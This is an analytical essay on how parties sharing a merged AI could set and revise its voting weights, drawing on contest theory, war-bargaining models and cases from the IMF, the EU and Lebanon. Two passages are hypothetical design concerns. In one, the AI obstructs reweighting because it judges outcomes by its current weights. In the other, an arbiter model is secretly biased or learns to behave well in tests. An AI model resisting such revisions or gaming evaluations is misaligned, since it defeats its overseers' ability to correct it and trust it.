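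Patience matters in the same way in the more general model in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996). If the partners are patient enough, an efficient arrangement eventually settles into full risk sharing, and the partners' shares stop changing. Otherwise the shares keep changing indefinitely.

Ligon and colleagues tested the rule on six years of data from 106 households in three villages in southern India. They compared it with full sharing, no sharing, and a rule that returns to the original shares whenever possible. In every village, the smallest-change rule's predictions had the highest correlation with households' actual consumption. The rule explained how a household's consumption responded to changes in its income, but wealthier households consumed less than it predicted. The result suggests that people who can't rely on courts arrive at something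 like this rule. However, the villagers faced swings in income, a much milder problem than changes in military power.

### What each party can still walk away with

Whether the weights ever need revising depends on what the parties keep. A party that has handed its computers, weapons and territory to the merged AI has no outside option. If every party has done this, none can threaten to leave, and the smallest-change rule never alters the weights.

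Fixed weights can also last when only one party is able to leave. Kocherlakota (1993) points out in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* that any fixed division works if it gives that party a large enough share. Suppose A keeps its data centres, B keeps nothing, and A would never need more than 55% to stay. A permanent 60:40 split in A's favour is then stable. This arrangement disadvantages B, which has no comparable way to insist on a larger share.

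When both parties keep something, they need to revise the weights only if no fixed division would satisfy both at all times. In the five-year example, A needs 55% in one year and B needs 50% in another, which add up to more than 100%. If A had never needed more than 45%, any fixed share for A from 45% to 50% would have kept both parties in the merger.

Penalties for leaving can make revisions unnecessary. In the coin-toss example, when next year matters half as much as this year, the strong party would stay in a permanent 50:50 split if leaving meant losing 6.7 of its 90 units in the first year. The merged AI could impose such a penalty by keeping some of the assets the party had contributed.

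Ligon and colleagues find that private assets make it easier for their owner to leave, but can also discourage leaving if the owner deposits them with the other parties as a bond. For example, A might put some of its remaining chips in a data centre on B's territory, where B could seize them if A left.

The weights are most stable if no party keeps any resources outside the merger, but this leaves the parties defenceless if the AI doesn't follow those weights. The parties may also regain outside options later. People who have given up their chips still know how to make more, so the parties would have to decide whether the merged AI may stop them from doing so.

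### Why a declining party might strike first

In the village model, a household that leaves only stops sharing, but a party that keeps weapons can also attack the others, and may want to do so while it is still strong.

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains this as a commitment problem. A declining state may attack a rising one because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect the rising state ever to attack. This can happen even when the two sides understand each other perfectly and agree about who is stronger, because the rising state can't commit to future restraint.

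Suppose A and B share one unit of resources a year and have linear utilities, and each year matters 95% as much as the one before. All present and future resources are then worth 20 units. A war would destroy 20% of them and give the rest to the winner. A has a 40% chance of winning a war fought this year but a 70% chance of winning one fought next year or later.

If B attacks now, it can expect

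$$0.6 \times 0.8 \times 20 = 9.6$$

If B waits, A can demand 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the resources from next year, which leaves B with 44%. Even if A lets B have everything this year, B can expect only

$$1 + 0.95 \times 20 \times 0.44 = 9.36$$

B therefore attacks, even though a permanent 50:50 split would be worth 10 to each party. That is better than war for B and much better for A, which expects only 6.4 from fighting. But B knows that A will want to renegotiate next year. The smallest-change rule doesn't help, because it would raise A's weight as soon as A became stronger.

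Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the parties save by not fighting. If the parties are very patient, a single shift leads to war when

$$\Delta(1-d) > d$$

where $\Delta$ is the increase in the rising party's chance of winning and $d$ is the fraction of resources that a war would destroy. When a war would destroy 20%, the shift has to exceed 25 percentage points, and A's is 30.

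Slower shifts in power are safer. If A's chance of winning rose by only ten points a year, A could let B have everything for three years before its own chance reached 70%. That would be worth 10.4 to B, so B wouldn't attack.

The problem can also arise when the parties are dividing a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it thought Stalin would use them to press for more, and war followed. In a merger, extra weight could likewise help a party demand more weight. According to Powell, such concessions needn't lead to war if each one changes the balance of power only slightly. Majority voting is dangerous by this standard, because a party that goes from 49% to 51% of the seats gains complete control. A weighted sum with diminishing returns is safer, since a small change in weight has a small effect.

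The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing strength, and Russia could not have made a believable promise to hold back in the Balkans. But Fearon thinks this fear only made Germany more willing to risk war, and that the war had other causes too. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that weak and rising states have also started wars, including Germany and Japan in the Second World War, though the theory implies that such states should wait. Parties to a merger would therefore be unwise to watch only the members that are losing power.

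AI could make shifts in power unusually large and sudden. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and concludes that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant.

### Making restraint believable

A rising party can make itself safer by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon interprets an old practice of European diplomacy this way. States that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. In the numerical example, A would prevent the war by limiting its future chance of winning to 68% instead of 70%. This would raise A's prospects from 6.4 to about 10.3, so A has good reason to accept the limit if B can verify it.

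Forethought suggests a more ambitious version, in which two powers grow at the same rate and each retaliates against small breaches by the other. This prevents power from shifting instead of compensating for the shift. It requires that each side can observe the other's resources, that both care enough about future cooperation, and that no single breach could be decisive. Arms control offers some precedents. The SALT and START treaties relied on satellites and inspections, while the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that each side remained vulnerable to the other.

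A, B and C could apply balanced growth to whatever they keep outside the merger, for example by counting each other's chips every year. This is vulnerable to secrecy, because if A builds a decisive technology in hiding, B will discover the whole shift in power at once, when it is too late to negotiate.

Forethought also considers agreements that expire after, say, 20 years. These limit the damage from a bad deal, but the new terms will reflect who is stronger at the time, and the parties may compete to strengthen their positions as the expiry date approaches. The smallest-change rule has no such deadline, although a party still gains by improving its outside option.

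AI might make promises easier to enforce. Each side could give an AI system the power to retaliate against a breach, even if retaliation no longer served that side's interests. Or each side could install a system that damages that side if it breaks the agreement. Making war more destructive can prevent it. If a war destroyed 30% of the resources in the numerical example instead of 20%, B would no longer attack. But an accidental war would then do more harm, and B would still have to verify that A's system worked as A claimed. Forethought acknowledges that this could be difficult and that early mechanisms would be relatively untested.

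The parties could instead build a joint AI-controlled force strong enough to deter any of them. In the past, such a force would have been too tempting to capture. Forethought thinks a jointly designed AI could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify, and is more hopeful than not that some combination of these methods would work.

A merged AI could enforce the agreement itself once it controlled more force than any party. Until then, a party that hands over its weapons first is at the mercy of those that haven't. The parties could reduce this danger by handing over weapons and chips in small, matched steps, so that no step gives anyone a large advantage. European states similarly merged their trade policies and, in many cases, their currencies gradually, partly to make war between them less likely.

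## Who may start a reweighting, and who must agree

Whatever rule A, B and C choose for revising the weights, somebody has to start a revision, somebody has to work out the new weights, and somebody has to approve them. A party can often control the outcome with only one of these powers. If only A can start a revision, for example, the weights will change only when A expects to gain.

How much the power to propose new weights is worth depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. Suppose all three parties must approve a proposal, and the merger ends if they don't. On their own, A could get 40% of the resources, B 20% and C 10%. If A writes the proposal and the others can only accept or reject it, A can keep 70%. If C writes it, C can keep 40%. But if the existing weights of 50, 30 and 20 continue after a failed vote, no party can take a share from another without its consent. That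 default protects whoever did best under the original weights, even if circumstances have changed a lot since.

### What can start a revision

The simplest way to start a reweighting is to schedule reviews on fixed dates, so that nobody has to accuse anyone else of holding too much weight. Forethought gives the example of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which allowed any party to call a review conference after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be. No party has called one.

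If the parties know the date of a review, they can build up their strength for it, as they can with agreements that expire. A random date would weaken the incentive to do so. With a 5% chance of a review each year, the average remaining wait would be 20 years, however long the parties had already waited.

If an automatic formula sets the weights, nobody has to decide to start a reweighting. For example, if the weights follow population, the AI can recalculate them every year, and the parties have to agree only once, when they adopt the formula. They still need a separate way to change the formula, because a measure that suits them today may stop making sense. A headcount would stop making sense, for instance, if one party began to copy digital minds.

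The parties could also name an event that starts a revision, such as a change of more than ten percentage points in any party's share of the world's computing hardware. A threshold like this ignores small fluctuations, but it gives a party near the threshold a reason to hide chips or buy a few more. Events that are hard to fake, such as a new party joining or an old one dissolving, make better triggers.

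No list of events will cover everything, so there is a case for letting a party petition for a revision. The treaty then has to limit how often a party can petition, or C could keep filing until the others gave it something to stop. Requiring the support of 30 seats would prevent this, but C, the party most likely to need a revision, has only 20 and could not petition alone. A high threshold can make petitions useless. The US Constitution lets two thirds of the state legislatures, now 34 of 50, require a convention to propose amendments, but this has never happened.

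Outside trustees have no seats to gain or lose. Britain uses independent commissions to redraw its parliamentary constituencies, and their history shows that trustees can do little if the people affected can reject their proposals. In 1969 the Labour government, which expected to lose seats under the new boundaries, had its MPs vote them down, and the 1970 election used the old ones. Under a 2020 act, the commissions' recommendations take effect without a vote in Parliament. The parties to a merged AI would have more trouble finding outside trustees, because almost everyone would have a stake in an AI that controls most of the world's resources.

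The AI itself would probably be the first to notice that the weights no longer fit the facts. But an AI that maximises a weighted sum has a reason to avoid revisions, because it judges the results by its current weights. With logarithmic utilities, weights of 50, 30 and 20 give the parties those percentages of the resources, and every other division scores lower by those weights. Such an AI would never choose to start a revision and might obstruct one. The parties would have to instruct it to carry out revisions whether or not its current goals favour them. More modestly, they could have the AI publish the relevant figures and announce when those figures meet a condition the parties have already agreed on.

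### How many seats it takes

Suppose the parties have 50, 30 and 20 seats and vote on any change to those numbers. The number of seats needed to pass a change determines which parties can make one.

| Seats needed | Who can pass a change | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| 51 to 70 | A with either partner | A |
| 71 to 80 | A and B | A or B |
| 81 to 100 | All three together | Anyone |

If a reweighting needs 51 seats to pass, A can join B to take all of C's seats, or join C to take all of B's. B and C can't do the same to A, because together they have only 50. If it needs 75, only C can still lose its seats this way. Above 80, no two can take the third's seats, but A and B also can't correct even an obvious mistake that favours C unless C agrees.

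C could ask for a narrower protection, under which no party loses seats without its own consent. The US Constitution protects the states' equal votes in the Senate this way. The drawback is that every revision would need the agreement of whichever party loses seats, perhaps in return for something else. Alternatively, a limit on the size of each change would let the others take seats from C, but only slowly.

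### Changes refused because of where they lead

With a threshold of 51, A and B could remove C's seats at any time, but C keeps them if B thinks ahead. Suppose A proposes seats of 60, 40 and 0. B would gain ten seats, and A and B together have the votes to pass the change. But A could then pass any later revision alone, including one that took B's 40 seats, so B refuses. B would accept only a change that left A with at most 50 seats, and A has no reason to propose one.

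Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, analyse this kind of problem in general, for societies in which each decision also determines who will hold power over the next one. They find that an arrangement can be stable because the alternatives that powerful groups would prefer are unstable. In the example here, the 50, 30 and 20 split of seats is stable because a 60, 40 and 0 split would not last.

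Their other main finding is that a group may block a change that would make everyone better off, because it would lead to further changes that the group opposes. In their simplest example, a ruling elite and the middle class would both prefer a constitutional monarchy to an absolute one. But a constitutional monarchy would give the middle class enough power to go on to full democracy, which the elite likes least, so the elite keeps the absolute monarchy.

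A merger could get stuck in the same way. Suppose A could respond to emergencies much faster if it had 51 seats, and this would benefit all three parties. B and C would still refuse, since A could use the 51st seat to take everything else. They would do better to give A separate emergency powers that carry no votes on weights.

This protection depends on B's patience. Suppose B values seats in proportion to their number and expects A to take them all away after a year. The deal then gives B 40 seats for one year, instead of 30 every year. B would take it only if next year mattered to it less than a quarter as much as this year. States and companies are usually more patient than that, but a government that expects to lose office soon may not be.

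The protection also fails if A and B can change the threshold in the same vote. They could adopt seats of 60, 40 and 0 and raise the threshold to 61. B could safely accept because A would then need B for any further change. A could also offer B much less than 40. B might accept even ten seats, because A could otherwise make a similar deal with C and leave B with none. C's safety therefore depends less on the threshold for changing the weights than on the threshold for changing that threshold.

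### Rules that survive their own vote

In *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), Barberà and Jackson call a voting rule self-stable if no alternative would get enough votes under that rule to replace it. In their model, members know roughly how often they are likely to want change and judge each rule by how often it will give them the result they want.

Suppose five parties have one vote each, and a change passes with a simple majority. Two parties are eager, and each has a 90% chance of supporting any proposed change. The other three are cautious, and each has a 10% chance. They all decide independently.

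Requiring four votes instead of three affects the outcome only when exactly three parties support a change. In about 98% of those cases, the supporters are the two eager parties and one cautious one. Each cautious party therefore opposes such a change about two thirds of the time and would prefer to require four votes. Because the cautious parties are a majority, they would vote to replace majority rule with the four-vote requirement.

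The four-vote rule lasts because the eager parties, who want the old rule back, have only two votes, and the cautious parties don't want to require unanimity. When exactly four parties support a change, each cautious party is usually one of the four, so a unanimity rule would block changes it supports.

Majority rule could have survived if the parties had required four votes to change the voting rule and three to decide everything else, since the cautious parties have only three votes. Barberà and Jackson prove that some self-stable combination of the two thresholds always exists. Many groups have no self-stable rule when one threshold must serve both purposes, and Barberà and Jackson consider such single-threshold constitutions dangerously simple.

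A, B and C would therefore be wise to set a separate, higher threshold for changing the rules. But the theorem doesn't cover a vote that also changes the voters' own weights. It also assumes that the parties can foresee how often they will want change, which is hard when their AI may alter the world quickly.

### The US House after 1920

The US Constitution requires a census every ten years and House seats in proportion to population. Until 1929, seats were not reallocated automatically after a census. Congress had to pass a new law each time, and the members voting on it included those whose states stood to lose seats.

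For a long time Congress made reapportionment easier by adding seats. After the 1910 census it enlarged the House to 433 seats, the smallest number at which no state lost any, and two new states brought the total to 435. The 1920 census found that, for the first time, most Americans lived in towns and cities. Plans to enlarge the House again failed, and with 435 seats several mostly rural states would have lost seats. Congress passed no reapportionment law, and nobody had the power to make it pass one.

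The old apportionment stayed in force until the elections of 1932. California kept 11 seats while its population rose from 2.4 million in 1910 to 5.7 million in 1930. By then it had about 516,000 people per representative, compared with a national average of about 281,000. The new apportionment gave California 20 seats.

Under the 1929 act, the President sends Congress a table of the seats due to each state after each census, and the table takes effect unless Congress passes a different law. Members who want to keep their old seats can therefore no longer do so just by preventing a vote on a new apportionment, and have to win a vote instead.

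This didn't end the arguments about the formula. After the 1940 census, the choice between two rounding methods determined whether one seat went to Michigan or Arkansas. In 1941 the Democrats, who controlled Congress, adopted the method that gave it to Arkansas, a safely Democratic state. That method is still in use. A dispute over one seat is much better than a decade without any reapportionment, and A, B and C could avoid even that dispute by specifying how to round before they know whom the rounding will favour.

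### The IMF's quota reviews

The governors of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, must also review members' quotas at least every five years. A member's quota sets how much it pays in and most of its voting power. Any change needs 85% of the votes and the consent of each member whose quota would change.

The United States has 17.46% of the quotas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*. Every member also gets the same number of basic votes, which reduces the American share of the votes to about 16.5%. The other members together have about 83.5%, just short of the 85% they need to pass a revision. The United States can therefore block any revision, including one that would reduce its share of the votes below 15% and so end its veto.

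The United States has used this power to block quota reform, so the fifteenth review ended in 2020 without a change, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2023), which monitors the IMF and the World Bank. Delaying a reform can be nearly as effective as refusing it. The governors agreed in 2010 to move more than 6% of the quotas towards emerging economies, but Congress didn't approve this until the end of 2015.

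The sixteenth review, which the governors completed in December 2023, raises every quota by half but leaves relative shares unchanged, so the United States keeps its veto, as the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* points out. China has about 6% of the quotas but about 17% of the world economy. Members left that mismatch to the seventeenth review, which is due by the end of 2028.

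In the seventeenth review, members were to have options for new shares, possibly with a new formula, by June 2025. The Bretton Woods Project (2025) reported that the deadline had slipped to spring 2026 and the goal had shrunk to a set of principles. The IMF (2026) published these in April as the Diriyah Guiding Principles. Under these principles, which contain no numbers, reviews should be regular and timely, the poorest members' shares should be protected, and no member's share should change excessively in a single review.

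The formula is part of the difficulty because each of its ingredients favours different members. The current one, from 2008, gives half the weight to the size of a country's economy and the rest to its openness to trade and finance, how much its external income fluctuates, and its reserves. The members have agreed to work on a new formula, but they disagree about whether the current one still meets the standards they set for it, which include being simple and broadly acceptable. Even if they agreed on a formula, it would only guide the negotiations.

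Meanwhile, the United States had not ratified even the sixteenth review by April 2026, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2026). In May the IMF extended the deadline for members to consent (*Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026). A draft amendment submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June would let the American governor accept an increase of about 41.5 billion SDRs, the IMF's unit of account. But on 14 October Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the IMF already had enough resources (*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*, 2026).

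The IMF's calendar has made reviews take place, but it can't produce new weights while one member can keep the old ones by doing nothing. In the table above, A can do the same at every threshold.

### The EU Council's change of formula

The members of the European Union replaced negotiated voting weights with a formula, even though each of them had a veto. Under the Nice Treaty, each government had a fixed number of votes in the Council, where ministers vote on laws. Germany, with 82 million people, had 29 votes, the same as France, Italy and Britain. Poland, with 38 million, had 27, and Malta had 3. When the union had 27 countries, a law needed 255 of the 345 votes and the support of a majority of the countries.

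Under the Lisbon Treaty, most laws instead need the support of 55% of the countries, representing 65% of the EU's population. Blocking a law normally takes at least four countries, so three large ones can't do it alone. Germany's share of the weight roughly doubled, from 8% of the votes to over 16% of the population. Poland's share stayed near 8%, so it no longer had almost as much weight as Germany.

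Poland and Spain blocked a similar formula at a summit in December 2003. In 2007 Poland proposed Penrose's square-root weights, which would have narrowed Germany's advantage. The others refused, and Poland eventually accepted a delay. The treaty came into force in December 2009, but the new rule did not take effect until November 2014, and through March 2017 any government could ask for a vote under the old one.

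Delaying a loss is an easy way to compensate the loser. If each year matters 95% as much as the one before, delaying a permanent loss by ten years makes it matter about 40% less. The politicians who sign will also probably be out of office when it arrives. Delay would help less in a merger if the parties expected the AI to make its most important decisions in the first few years.

Under the new rule, nobody had to negotiate new weights when Britain left in 2020, because the population shares of the remaining countries adjusted automatically. The Council also updates the population figures every year. Under the old rule, the members had to write Croatia's seven votes into the accession treaty when it joined in 2013.

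A, B and C could copy this sequence: unanimous approval for a formula, a delay before it starts, and automatic updates afterwards. It works better with population than with most other measures, because governments publish the figures and no country can double its population in a year. Shares of computing power or contributions to the AI's research would be much easier to manipulate.

### Letting an AI decide

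A formula can't cover circumstances that nobody foresaw. Owen Cotton-Barratt's idea of settling only the principles might help. In his reply to finm, he presented it as an extension of Forethought's clause for cancelling bad deals, since parties who trust a wiser successor to cancel a deal could perhaps trust it with the rest. He doubted that people can yet see what a wise agreement would look like, and guessed that it would be quite different from the deals under discussion.

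For a merger, this would mean that the treaty contains principles for sharing influence and a later AI turns them into weights. A, B and C wouldn't have to guess now which measure will still make sense in 30 years. But one decision-maker would then have the power both to compute the weights and, in effect, to approve them.

Forethought concedes, in discussing wagers on moral questions, that the parties would have to negotiate the choice of model and prompt. For weights, the prompt alone could decide the result. A would want to ask the arbiter which weights reflect each party's contribution, B which weights treat people equally, and C which moral view is best supported. In arguing over the wording, the parties would repeat their original argument about the basis for the weights.

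If the arbiter model already exists, each party can privately test it on the question many times before signing. Everyone then knows its answer in advance, so choosing the arbiter is the same as choosing the weights. The parties can prevent this by naming a model that doesn't exist yet, but then they can't test it, and its developer could secretly bias it. This would be a particular concern if the developer were based in A's territory.

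The parties could fix some of this. They could test candidates on invented disputes and then swap the names, so that the party with A's population and contributions is called C. An arbiter whose answer changes with the names is biased. The parties could test a future model in the same way before it starts the job, and each could have the right to reject one or two candidates. None of these measures would detect an arbiter that has learned to behave well in tests, or one that sincerely holds a moral view that happens to favour A.

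Negotiating over an arbiter can still be easier than over weights, as long as the parties are unsure what the arbiter will decide. As with OscarD's joint superintelligence, each party can sign hoping to be proved right, but a disappointed party will look for a way to reject the result.

The parties could limit the damage by giving the arbiter only the power to compute, and by borrowing the default from the 1929 act. The arbiter's proposed weights would take effect unless parties with at least 71 of the 100 seats voted against them. With seats of 50, 30 and 20, A and B could reject a proposal together, but no other pair or single party could. If the treaty also limited each change to five seats and allowed one revision every ten years, an arbiter would need a century to take all of A's seats. Honest corrections would be just as slow, so the parties would have to decide whether they feared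 a bad arbiter more than outdated weights.

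## When the weights themselves become the main conflict

A larger weight helps a party in every later decision, so it can be worth far more than winning a single vote. Suppose the merged AI controls 100 units of resources a year and divides them in proportion to the weights, and each year matters 95% as much as the one before. One extra percentage point of weight, held permanently, is then worth 20 units in total. Five points are worth 100 units, as much as winning a vote that gives a party all of one year's resources. If the weights can change, the parties may put more effort into changing them than into running the AI well.

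### How much the parties would spend

Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, sets out a simple model from the economist Gordon Tullock. Each of $n$ parties spends as much as it likes to win part of a prize worth $V$. A party's share of the prize equals its share of the total spending, and nobody gets any spending back. A party that spends $g$ while the others together spend $G$ ends up with

$$\frac{g}{g+G}\,V - g$$

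It should keep spending until one more unit would add only one unit to its winnings, which happens when $VG/(g+G)^2 = 1$. If all the parties are alike, $G$ is $(n-1)g$, so each spends $V(n-1)/n^2$ and together they spend

$$\frac{n-1}{n}\,V$$

Two parties waste half of the prize, three waste two thirds and four waste three quarters. If A, B and C were equals competing for five points of weight worth 100 units, they would spend 67 units on the contest. Each would be left with 11 units, compared with 33 if they split the points equally without a contest.

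The formula assumes that the parties value the prize equally, pay the same price for influence, don't mind risk, choose their spending at the same time and compete only once. It also assumes that the spending produces nothing useful. Other versions of the model in Corchón's survey give different results:

- If a party has to quadruple its spending to double its influence, the total waste falls by half, to 33 units in the example.
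- If A and B pay the same price for influence and C pays at least twice as much, C does best to spend nothing. A and B then get all five points.
- If one of two parties values the prize more than 2.4 times as highly as the other, it does better in the contest than with an equal split.

Identical parties would all gain from a ban on competing, but in the last case one party would vote against it.

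Overconfidence can make the waste worse. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Sekeris, 2025) finds that parties who overestimate the effect of their own spending can together spend more than the prize is worth. Beyond a certain level, which depends on the number of parties, more overconfidence makes them spend less.

### Lobbying whoever sets the weights

Letting an arbiter set the weights wouldn't end the competition, because the parties would lobby the arbiter. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) studied such lobbying inside companies and described three "influence costs". Employees waste time trying to sway managers. Managers make worse decisions when employees distort or withhold information. The measures a company takes against lobbying also prevent some good decisions.

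An honest and intelligent manager would not solve the problem. A manager may promise to promote the most productive worker, but when the time comes, the manager will want to promote whoever is best qualified for the new job, so workers work on their credentials instead of their jobs. Managers can't ignore lobbying either, because the people with a stake in a decision are often the ones who know the relevant facts. An AI arbiter would be in the same position if it had to ask A, B and C about their own populations, data centres and moral debates.

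Milgrom and Roberts therefore argue for limiting what managers can decide and how much the people affected can take part in the decisions. In *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities and Efficient Organization Design*, Milgrom (1988) recommends these limits especially for decisions that greatly affect who gets what but otherwise matter little to the organisation. Choosing between weights of 50/30/20 and 48/31/21 is probably a decision of this kind, but deciding whether to give a party enough weight to stop it from leaving is not, because the merger depends on it.

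Such limits can lead to worse decisions. Promotion by seniority, for example, gives workers little reason to lobby, but it sometimes puts the wrong person in an important job. Michael Powell's *An Influence-cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries* nevertheless finds that rigid practices that look inefficient can be the best response to lobbying.

Pressure on the weights is likely to be strongest when a party is in decline. Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts (1992), in *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes*, conclude that the prospect of decline and layoffs creates extra influence costs in companies with several divisions, which helps explain why companies sell their failing divisions. The parties to a merged AI can't easily sell a declining member.

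### Manipulating each basis for the weights

If the weights follow moral evidence, a party can slant that evidence by paying only for research that is likely to favour its view. Milgrom and Roberts describe a similar problem for the US Congress, which relies on the military for information about military budgets. Congress knows the information may be slanted, but it can't distinguish career ambitions and rivalries between the services from real concern about national security.

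If weights depend on headcount, the most extreme trick would be to copy digital minds, but a state can also raise its numbers by granting citizenship more freely or by counting people who have moved abroad.

If the weights follow contributions, each party will supply whatever the formula measures. A formula that counted chips would reward A for filling its data centres with obsolete hardware and would give B no credit for safety research that nobody knew how to measure.

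Bargaining power counts only if the other parties believe in it, so basing weights on it encourages displays of force. In Lebanon, custom reserves the post of speaker of parliament for a Shiite Muslim. According to Schulhofer-Wohl, in *The Lebanese Civil War, 1975-1990*, the first Shiite speaker took office in 1948 only after Shiite politicians had threatened street violence. A display of force can also backfire by frightening a rival into striking first.

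Weights that reward accuracy depend on which predictions count. Suppose party A is better at forecasting the economy and party B is better at forecasting the weather. In its own field, each party gives the event that happens a probability of 80%, while its rival gives it 60%. If they start with equal weights, five questions from each field leave the weights equal. Seven questions about the economy and three about the weather give A 76% of the weight, and ten about the economy give it 95%. Critch and Russell's formula uses everything the AI observes, but somebody still has to decide where to put the sensors. A party could also gain weight by causing an event it had predicted, such as a power failure.

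Some of these contests are less wasteful than others. According to Corchón, a planner would often stop contests that produce nothing of value but might subsidise those that produce something useful, such as research. Parties that compete by supplying chips or improving their forecasts at least leave the AI with more chips or better forecasts, while parties that compete with threats give it nothing.

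### Lebanon's seats

Lebanese politicians have argued about population for more than a century, although it should be the easiest of these measures to check. Lebanon divides its parliamentary seats between religious communities. When France governed the country after the First World War, officials had to decide whether to count emigrants, most of whom were Christian. The figures below, from Jaulin's *Démographie et politique au Liban sous le Mandat* (2009), show how much this decision mattered in the 1932 census.

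| People included | Christians | Muslims |
|---|---|---|
| Residents only | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| Residents and emigrants who left after August 1924 | 52.5% | 46.3% |
| Residents and all emigrants | 58.5% | 40.4% |

In 1943, shortly before independence, Lebanon's head of state, Ayoub Tabet, extended the vote to many more emigrants. He used the new numbers to give Christians 32 seats and Muslims 22, although the previous chamber had been split 22 to 20. Muslim leaders threatened to boycott the election. Negotiators first agreed on 29 and 24, and a British official then suggested a 6:5 ratio, or 30 seats to 25, until a new census could settle the question of the emigrants. President Béchara al-Khoury kept postponing that census, and Lebanon has not held one since 1932.

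The ratio lasted until 1989, when Lebanese members of parliament met in Taif, Saudi Arabia, to negotiate an end to a civil war that had begun in 1975. They agreed on equal numbers of Christian and Muslim seats, which lowered the Christian share only from about 55% to 50%. But the agreement also moved some powers from the president, always a Maronite Christian, to the Sunni Muslim prime minister.

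Without a census, nobody can say with authority how far the equal split between Christians and Muslims is from their actual shares of the population. Annahar's *New report reveals substantial demographic changes in Lebanon* (2019) reports one research firm's estimate that the Christian population had grown by 174.5% since 1932 and the Muslim population by 785.1%. L'Orient Today's *Christians constitute 19.4 percent of Lebanon's population* contrasts the 19.4% estimate with a historian's figure of about 35%.

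Many people prefer not to know the real numbers. In The Nation's *In Lebanon, a Census Is Too Dangerous to Implement*, the head of a Beirut statistics company says he has counted every citizen but won't release the data. He defends the existing shares as a compromise that keeps the peace.

Politicians can still change the numbers without a census. *1994 Naturalization Decree* (Hourani, 2011) reports that a decree in 1994 gave citizenship to 157,216 people, mostly Sunni and Shiite Muslims. The decree was partly an attempt to correct problems caused by using the disputed 1932 census to decide who was a citizen, so one side could see it as a remedy while the other saw it as manipulation. The argument about people abroad also continues. Libnanews' *Législatives* (2026) reported that in October 2026 expatriate voting was among the subjects of ten proposals to change the electoral law.

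### What caused the war

Scholars disagree about how much the 6:5 ratio contributed to the war, and even about whether it was out of date from the start. The political scientist Rania Maktabi, quoted in The Nation, argues that modern Lebanon has always had a Muslim majority. By Jaulin's figures, the country had slightly more Christian than Muslim residents in 1932.

Schulhofer-Wohl traces the many issues in Lebanon's civil war back to the National Pact, the 1943 agreement on sharing power. In this account, Lebanese parties put most of their effort into defending or renegotiating the institutions of government and neglected urgent social and economic problems. The parties to a merged AI should fear this outcome most. Bou Nassif (2025), in *Lebanon*, also blames a system that failed to make room for the rapid rise of the Shiites, but adds external causes.

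Others emphasize those external causes more. Makdisi and Sadaka (2005), in *The Lebanese Civil War, 1975–90*, consider outside intervention crucial, though they also report that Maronite leaders tended to ignore Muslim calls for more equal shares. The fighting began with a clash between a Maronite party and Palestinian armed groups. According to the publisher's summary of *The Breakdown of the State in Lebanon, 1967–1976*, el-Khazen (2020) rejects the standard explanations and stresses the Arab-Israeli conflict, the Palestine Liberation Organization and rivalries between Arab states.

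The political scientist Elizabeth Picard, whom Jaulin cites, objects to the focus on demography because Lebanon was never meant to be governed by simple majorities. She points out that after the war Christians held half the seats although they made up about 40% of the population. But the district boundaries used in 1992 and 1996 let Muslim voters elect most of the Christian members, so Christians could no longer rely on those seats to block decisions.

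Lebanon is therefore weak evidence that outdated weights cause wars, but better evidence that temporary weights can last much longer than intended. Its ratio was supposed to last until the next census, but it survived for 46 years and changed only after a long war.

### Experiments

Experiments could separate causes that one country's history can't, but no published experiment seems to have had people or language-model agents bargain over their own voting weights and then make a series of decisions using those weights. The players in the experiment by Herbst and colleagues bargained over a prize, not over their say in later decisions.

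Laboratory versions of Tullock's contest suggest his model may underestimate the waste. In one early test, pairs of players together spent an average of 56% of the prize's value, compared with the predicted 50%. When the experimenters made the result depend much more sharply on who spent more, the pairs spent 84%. Players may enjoy winning for its own sake, want to beat their rival, or misjudge their chances. Language-model agents might not share these tendencies, so their results could differ.

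Milgrom and Roberts report that people in bargaining experiments easily agree to split ten dollars equally. People are more likely to haggle and fail to agree when they are dividing something more complicated and no answer stands out as fair. Setting weights is probably one of these harder cases, because equal shares, population, contribution and power suggest different answers.

Game theory doesn't give a single answer either. Suppose A and B each demand a percentage of the weight, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 100%. If A expects B to demand 30%, A should demand 70%, and the same reasoning supports any other split. It even supports both demanding everything, because neither could then gain by asking for less.

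### Making the weights less worth fighting over

Many remedies work by making the prize smaller. The table shows how much A, B and C would spend in Tullock's model if they were equals and each year again mattered 95% as much as the one before.

| What the parties compete for | Value today | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Five points of weight, permanently | 100 units | 67 units |
| One point, permanently | 20 units | 13 units |
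| Five points, starting in 10 years | 60 units | 40 units |
| Five points, starting in 30 years | 21 units | 14 units |
| Five points, for the next 10 years only | 40 units | 27 units |

A cap on each change saves money only if it also limits the total change over time. With a cap of one point a year, the parties would spend 13 units every year, and after five years they would have spent as much as in a single five-point contest. A cap also gives them time to detect fraud before much weight has moved. But it offers little protection under majority voting, where one seat can change who holds power.

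Making the weights expire doesn't reduce the spending either. If the parties compete for the same five points every ten years, they spend only 27 units on each contest but 67 units, in today's terms, on the whole series.

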